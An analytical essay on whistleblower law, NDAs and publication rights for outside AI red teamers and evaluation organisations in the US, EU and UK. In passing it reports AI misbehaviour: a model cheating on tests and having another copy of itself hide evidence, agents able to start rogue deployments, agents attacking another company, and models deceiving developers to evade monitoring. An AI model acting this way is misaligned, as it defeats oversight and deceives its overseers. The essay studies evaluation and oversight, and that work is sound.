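Under SB 53, a covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which seems to describe a red teamer. But according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, neither this law nor California's general whistleblower statute covers contractors, and evaluation organisations get no protection from retaliation. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. A chemist who tests for only ten days probably couldn't make that case.

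Staff at an organisation like METR could try to argue that the definition covers them, because they are employees, though not the developer's, and it doesn't specify whose employee a person must be. However, the law requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights by posting notices in the developers' own workplaces, which suggests that the legislature had only the developers' staff in mind.

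Unless the company has broken the law, even an employee is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a danger. Such a risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. LawAI complains that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough.

SB 53 helps outside testers indirectly. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires the largest ones to follow their own published safety policies. A tester who tells a state official in confidence that a developer has broken either rule is reporting a suspected violation of law, which is one condition of the federal trade-secret immunity. Before SB 53, she would have had to find some other law the developer might have broken.

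Large developers must also publish a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Once that information is public, an NDA with the usual exceptions no longer prevents a tester from repeating it. But a summary could mention her involvement without revealing how long she had to test the model.

California law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it doesn't release that person from an NDA. Few red-team findings would qualify. Most of the listed incidents require actual harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, which is where a red teamer is likely to see it.

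Reports from covered employees may not reach the public. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General only has to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. An official might make a developer fix a dangerous fault without the developer's customers ever learning about it.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. Earlier drafts did, but the final version dropped those protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets members of the public report critical safety incidents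 but does not release them from their contracts.

An older New York law is more useful to testers. Section 740 of the state's labour law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects both employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal and threatens far fewer than 50 people. Before going to a public body, they must usually tell the company and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Red teamers can easily meet this condition because their job is to tell the company about problems.

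Section 740 also has gaps. It covers paid workers and individual contractors, so an unpaid tester like Labenz would probably fall outside it. A contractor who employs an assistant may also lose protection, because the law excludes contractors who are employers. METR's employees could use the law against METR, but OpenAI isn't their employer. The law doesn't protect statements to the press. It bans retaliation but doesn't explicitly void NDAs, though a tester could argue that a lawsuit over her report is a forbidden penalty.

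Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, argues that AI companies' NDAs and severance agreements discourage people from reporting to the government. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or appropriate people at the company (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would not protect statements to journalists.

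The bill would suit complaints about rushed releases because it covers any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, so a tester wouldn't need to show that the developer broke a law. She could report, for example, that she warned the developer on Monday and that it launched the model unchanged on Friday. The bill also forbids blacklisting, which might help a contractor whom the developer stops inviting to test its models. An employee or contractor who won her case could get her position back and double any back pay she was owed.

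But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, which leaves out volunteers. The definition also seems to leave a gap for evaluation organisations, which pay their own staff, because the developer could retaliate by cutting off their access.

The bill says that no contract can waive its rights and remedies, but it doesn't expressly ban NDAs that discourage reports. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add such a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17. It also wants protection for public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

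Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed it as still in committee in June, more than a year after its introduction. That month, Grassley and Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

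A rival proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, could also weaken state protections. This discussion draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress seemed to be moving slowly, though: Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

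### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive gives outside testers much better protection. It requires member states to protect employees, self-employed people, volunteers, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier, so a freelance chemist, an unpaid red teamer and an employee of an evaluation organisation can all qualify. Protection against retaliation also covers organisations connected with the whistleblower through her work, so it could stop a developer from cancelling an evaluation organisation's contract because one of its staff made a report.

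The directive also protects a person from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. She can't sign this protection away.

The directive applies only to breaches of certain EU laws, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and to reduce serious risks. A tester who believes that a developer ignored a grave fault could report it to the European Commission's AI Office, which has a channel for whistleblowers. She can be mistaken, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach, so disliking the launch schedule would not be enough.

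The directive also protects statements to the press, but under stricter conditions. Normally the whistleblower must first report to an authority and wait for it to act, usually for up to three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

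A tester who lives in Germany can rely on the German law that implements the directive, but many developers are American, and her NDA may choose California law and California courts. A German court probably would not let the contract remove her protection, but an American court might.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 makes an agreement between a worker and an employer void if it prevents a protected disclosure. Workers can report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. They can go to the press if they aren't acting for personal gain, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances, and if they meet further conditions, such as having already told the employer.

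"Worker" covers more people than "employee", including many agency staff and some contractors. It generally excludes volunteers and people genuinely in business for themselves, so the chemist might not qualify.

She could still argue in court that the public interest outweighs her duty of confidence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1980s), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because drivers might otherwise be wrongly convicted. A leaked AI evaluation would clearly be similar, and the defence isn't limited to employees. But it depends on a judge's view of the particular facts, so it is risky to rely on in advance.

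The table compares the main laws. "Press" means a statement to journalists or directly to the public.

| Law | Developer's employee | Paid contractor | Unpaid tester | Press | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Some | No | No | No | In force |
| New York's section 740 | Yes | Usually | Probably not | No | In force |
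| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not passed by August 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | With conditions | In force |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Some | Probably not | With conditions | In force |

### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and co-authors, addresses a risk that researchers face even without signing an NDA. Developers' terms of use often forbid what red teamers do, so a researcher can lose her account or be sued.

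The paper asks developers to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, they would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompts, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants. Developers could also explain suspensions and let researchers appeal.

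Some developers have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its security bounty, but the bounty excludes jailbreaks and Anthropic decides who qualifies. The paper proposed limiting such discretion because a company could use it to favour researchers who are less critical of its products.

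A safe harbour doesn't release a tester from an NDA. It waives claims that a developer might otherwise bring over how she did her research, such as a claim that she broke the terms of use, but the NDA is a separate promise. A student who jailbreaks a public chatbot from her own account can benefit from a safe harbour, but a tester who publishes results from an unreleased snapshot is revealing something she agreed to keep secret. She also can't easily claim to have followed the developer's disclosure rules, since the NDA is one of them.

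### One finding in San Francisco and Berlin

Suppose a developer pays a freelance chemist to test a model it is preparing to release. She shows the developer that the model gives substantial help with planning a nerve-agent attack. The developer releases the model unchanged and states in the system card that outside experts found no serious weaknesses in chemistry. The chemist has signed an NDA with no end date.

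If she lives in San Francisco, SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she is a contractor. She can still write to California's Attorney General in confidence. The system card appears to contain a false statement about a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits, so the federal immunity should protect her from a trade-secret claim. The developer could still sue her for breaking the NDA, and she would have to argue that public policy prevents a court from enforcing it. If the company made the same claim to investors, she could also go to the SEC, which has the clearest rule against using an NDA to stop her. No Californian or federal whistleblower law described here would protect her if she gave an interview to a newspaper.

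An employee on the developer's safety team who sent the Attorney General the same report would have much more protection, because SB 53 would prevent the company from enforcing an NDA against her or firing her for sending it. But SB 53 would give her no more right to speak to the newspaper than it gives the chemist.

If the chemist lives in Berlin, she can report to the AI Office that the developer probably broke the AI Act by ignoring a grave risk. The developer can't lawfully hold her liable under the NDA or drop her in retaliation, and the same would be true if she had worked for free. If the AI Office doesn't take appropriate action in time, she can tell a newspaper. She might be able to do so at once, since help with a nerve agent could well count as a manifest danger to the public, though she risks a court disagreeing. In either case she should reveal only what is needed to expose the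 breach. She could give the newspaper the date of her warning and a general description of the fault, but sharing the transcript would be hard to justify.

If the model instead refused all her requests and she objects only that ten days was too short, she would probably have to keep that complaint to herself in both cities. A short test is not clearly a breach of the AI Act, and in California it involves a false statement only if the developer misdescribed the test.

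## What publication rights have evaluation organisations negotiated?

Unless the law releases a tester from an NDA, what she can publish depends on the terms she accepted before the test. Individual experts usually have to accept the developer's terms, but evaluation organisations can negotiate because developers that want a credible outside opinion have few places to get one. In 2026, some of these organisations negotiated better publication terms and permission to disclose them.

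METR told readers about its terms before it managed to improve them. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a "note on independence" with a footnote about OpenAI's review. Sato defended that review as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. METR included similar notes in later reports, warning that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

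METR changed one phrase between those later notes. In November 2025 it considered itself free to publish whatever depended only on "access" that was by then public. In June 2026, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote "information" instead. The newer wording may let METR publish slightly more about the evaluation process. For example, METR could presumably repeat the length of a test if OpenAI had put it in a system card, even though that has nothing to do with access to the model. The change may mean nothing, and METR didn't comment on it.

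OpenAI approved some unflattering material in the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR also described incidents OpenAI had told it about, in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But METR concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with a conclusion that threatened the launch.

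### A report that no company could veto

METR dropped the approval requirement in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied the AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company got a private report and decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company had the right to approve. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response.

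METR has published an uncomfortable finding about four companies whose cooperation it needs. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), although the agents couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

METR listed the concessions it made to get this freedom. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

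The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the removals it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also acknowledged its own restraint. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although no contract forbade such comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer choosing between two developers might have wanted them compared.

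### The September pledges

Pressure for closer scrutiny grew after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September 2026.

Both pledges were mainly about access, which doesn't guarantee that the public hears anything. Anthropic does expect evaluators to share their evidence and conclusions publicly, but that leaves open what happens when Anthropic can't publish the evidence.

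On 22 September, OpenAI set out seven principles for assessments in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and could request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under the principles, assessors should be able to reach their own conclusions about whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

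How long publication is delayed depends on whether the repair period ends on a fixed date or only when the developer considers the problem solved. If the developer decides, the faults that are hardest to fix could stay secret the longest.

OpenAI also wants assessors to test "safety claims", which are specific assertions that evidence can confirm or refute. A claim should identify the risks and conditions it covers, as well as its assumptions and limits. Testing such claims could make publication easier, because an evaluator who can't reveal a training log might still be able to report that the log doesn't support one of OpenAI's claims.

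### The November agreements with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The four organisations have different jobs and have made different terms public.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

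A right to "request" redactions sounds weaker than the right of approval in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. Still, Transluce expects that redactions could limit the evidence it can share, so it evidently doesn't think it can simply refuse them. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

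Transluce has a contractual route to OpenAI's board, whereas Nathan Labenz had to find a board member through friends in 2022. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI will be able to compare them with the published version. The public still has to trust the committee to act on anything alarming.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is much stricter than redaction because it blocks all findings about those models, even those that contain no secrets. If an internal model lies to its users, Transluce can tell the board committee but not the public. It's unclear whether Transluce could publish the result if OpenAI later released the model. If OpenAI cancelled the model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the result might never be published.

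It's also unclear how much Transluce may say about the existence of such a result, because its right to report the effect of OpenAI's restrictions appears in the passage on redactions, and it lists the ban on internal-only results separately. A reader of the final report may know only that Transluce examined an internal model and has published nothing about it.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will publish one report on whether training encourages such attempts, and another on whether they occur in tests or internal use and whether anyone would notice. Each report will include the questions Apollo couldn't answer.

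OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes this term from Apollo's announcement. The term gives Apollo a useful argument in a dispute, because OpenAI has to identify something confidential. But nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential, so a developer that wants to hide a bad result can usually find a legitimate reason to cut the evidence.

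Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This right covers cuts that leave a conclusion intact but make it impossible to check, which Transluce's right, as Transluce describes it, does not. Apollo calls its rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and it considers OpenAI's agreement to these rights an essential part of the pilot.

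METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and METR will choose its own priorities within that run. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring. It's less clear what METR may publish about either assessment.

Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the work proceeds, which doesn't commit it to reporting any particular result. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is happy for OpenAI to get the help.

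The table compares these terms with those METR had for its November reports on Anthropic, which the next part describes.

| Evaluator and developer | Planned or actual publication | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator may say about the limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | One report | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; which requests for access OpenAI refused | Transluce |
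| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Mowshowitz |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Learnings and findings" | Not stated | Not stated | Mowshowitz |
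| METR at Anthropic | Two reports, already published | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them | METR |

### What a gap in a report means

A right to mention redactions is valuable even when evaluators can't reveal what they removed, because it also lets readers put more trust in the unmarked parts of a report.

Suppose developers cut something important from 20 of 100 evaluation reports. If evaluators can't mention cuts, readers can't tell which reports are affected and should give each a 20% chance of having an important gap. If evaluators can mention cuts and always do, those 20 reports carry a warning and readers know the other 80 are complete.

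In practice, evaluators will miss some gaps or misjudge their importance. If they warn readers about only 15 of the 20, then 5 of the 85 reports without a warning will have an important gap. That is 5.9%, which is still much lower than 20%.

The right also gives the developer a reason to avoid cuts. A company that removes a page from a report under an ordinary NDA may face no consequences. If the evaluator can write that the company removed the main evidence for a conclusion, journalists and customers can ask why.

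Readers can't tell from a warning that evidence is missing whether that evidence was good or bad for the developer. Companies remove harmless trade secrets as well as embarrassing facts, and when a company removes a lot for commercial reasons, it is harder to guess why it removed any particular passage.

METR's work on Anthropic is the best test so far. When METR reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report, it had read five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to indicate where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

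The redactions were much heavier in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

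This reason is plausible. If a company has found an effective way to use AI to build better AI, its competitors would be eager to read about it, and people who worry about a race between developers should not want them to. Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, but both motives would lead it to remove much the same material.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, though METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. They also know that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure about it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. If METR hadn't had the right to describe the redactions, readers would probably have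 assumed either that it had published all the evidence or that it had argued its case badly.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

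The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

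Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it how close to 2 the company's estimate was. Only an evaluator with the private version could have noticed the difference, and an ordinary NDA might have prevented it from saying so. This is the clearest example so far of an evaluator using its publication rights to correct the impression a developer had given.

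But the correction came about three months after the risk report, a long time when the question is how fast AI is improving. METR's assessment did get attention, though. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation. A report can evidently influence public debate even if readers can't see most of its evidence.

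### A standard for reporting the conditions

These agreements are hard to compare because each evaluator decides which terms to describe. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that is meant to help. It covers the minimum conditions under which an outside evaluation should take place. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report.

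Transluce has announced many of the conditions of its work with OpenAI. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

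Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports have tended to omit these facts. If every evaluator reported its conditions against the same standard, readers would notice missing answers and could compare evaluators' access. They could see, for instance, that one organisation had six weeks inside a company and another had two weeks of remote access.

Readers can learn as much from a refused request for access as from a redaction. If Transluce asked to see the records of a particular training run and OpenAI declined, Transluce would have no finding to publish and OpenAI would have nothing to redact. A report that described only redactions would then look complete even though it omitted the refusal.

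A reporting standard can't improve the conditions by itself. Transluce will still be barred from publishing internal-only results after it documents the ban. The standard also doesn't address evaluations that end without a report, which METR's pilot allowed by letting companies leave silently. To address those, evaluators would have to announce each evaluation when it begins, as Transluce and Apollo did in November.

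### What employees may tell an evaluator

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things in conversation that they would never find in a document. For anyone investigating a rushed release, this is the main advantage of an embedded assessment, and the November terms tightly restrict it.

Apollo can publish information based on its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers and explain how this limits its conclusions.

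Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off one of its monitoring systems for a week in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records and report any it found without relying on the engineer, subject to OpenAI's redactions. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers wouldn't know whether the engineer was mistaken or OpenAI didn't want to confirm something embarrassing. It isn't clear how much of the engineer's story Apollo could reveal when explaining what it couldn't confirm.

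OpenAI has a reasonable case for attestation. Employees sometimes repeat rumours or know only part of a story, and a published report turns a casual remark into evidence against the company. But the procedure could discourage employees from talking, because Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm a statement, and OpenAI may be able to guess who made it.

The rule matters most for complaints about rushed testing. If the Washington Post's sources on GPT-4o had gone to an embedded evaluator instead, the evaluator could have checked OpenAI's records to see how long the tests took. Independently establishing that staff felt pressured would have been much harder, and the evaluator could not have published that complaint until OpenAI confirmed it. An anonymous call to a newspaper can therefore still tell the public more about rushed testing than an official assessment can.

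Apollo is also limited in which OpenAI employees it can talk to. According to NPR, assessors contacted by someone who isn't on OpenAI's pre-approved list must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a launch therefore can't discuss it with them privately unless she is on the list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

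A month before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved communication with METR. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI announced the firings on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

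The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

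The two accounts could overlap. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still send it something he isn't allowed to share, or use an insecure route. OpenAI would then have a valid complaint about confidentiality, even if the information was important for safety and the evaluator needed it. An outsider would have to know what the researchers sent and what OpenAI's rules permitted at the time to judge whether dismissal was fair, and neither side's public statements settle this.

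The dismissals may make other employees more careful, whatever the reason for them, because those employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least one of the three connects it with METR. The researchers describe this chilling effect in their letter, and although they have an obvious interest in the dispute, their fear is reasonable. Whistleblower laws would give such employees little help, because they mostly protect reports made to authorities or within the company, not to an outside evaluation organisation.

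A clear list of approved contacts could reassure the people on it, since nobody could accuse them of a breach just for talking to Apollo. But it makes an unofficial conversation with anyone not on the list look more like misconduct.

### Objections to the November terms

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

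Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. An employee who lacked Slack and could discuss company business only with approved colleagues would hardly feel like an employee. Slack messages would also be strong evidence about the testing process, because they are dated and written before anyone knows how a launch will turn out. If staff complained that they needed another week, an evaluator could quote the message or at least confirm that it existed.

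Companies have sensible reasons to keep outsiders out of Slack. Staff use it to discuss unannounced products and each other, and they might write less frankly if they knew evaluators were reading. A company could let evaluators search only the channels about safety testing, but it would then be choosing what they saw.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let in credible organisations to do valuable work, but he also thinks the programme clearly falls short of the access that Altman promised. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce likewise writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

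OpenAI didn't dispute the comparison in its statement to NPR. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. Ahmad wrote on X that the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it had chosen the ones that mattered most for testing its safety claims.

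Ahmad's answer is fair if the purpose is to check particular claims, since an evaluator doesn't need to read every conversation in the company to determine whether a monitor catches deception. The answer is less convincing if the purpose is to discover problems OpenAI hasn't thought of, because the company has decided in advance which material is relevant. The promised expansion would help, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

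The assessors' own interests also deserve some scrutiny. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects and would presumably like to continue. Their joint publications include some unwelcome results, such as evidence that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what a user asks for during training. This suggests that a close relationship doesn't always prevent criticism. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the worry that an evaluator might go easy on a future employer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

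### Auditors under the White House Accord

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes the November assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what standards the auditors will be checking.

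It is unclear what these auditors will be allowed to publish, or whether they will publish anything. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that warned about assessors who depend on future access, describes auditing as outside verification based on deep access to non-public information. Auditors with that much access will have to keep some of what they learn secret. AVERI's pilot audit of Gemini ended in a confidential report to Google. Financial auditors, by contrast, keep a company's records private but publish a signed opinion on its accounts.

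An opinion of that kind would suit AI fairly well. An auditor could state publicly that a company followed its testing policy, that it didn't, or that the auditor couldn't tell, and keep the evidence confidential. Even one line confirming that the company had finished its planned tests before launch would help resolve a complaint about a rushed release.

If OpenAI's assessors count as its auditors under the accord, the accord apparently allows very different publication terms. Apollo has promised two reports and an account of what it couldn't check, while Goodfire has promised only to share what it learns as it goes. A company that wanted to meet the December deadline with minimal publicity could ask for terms like Goodfire's.
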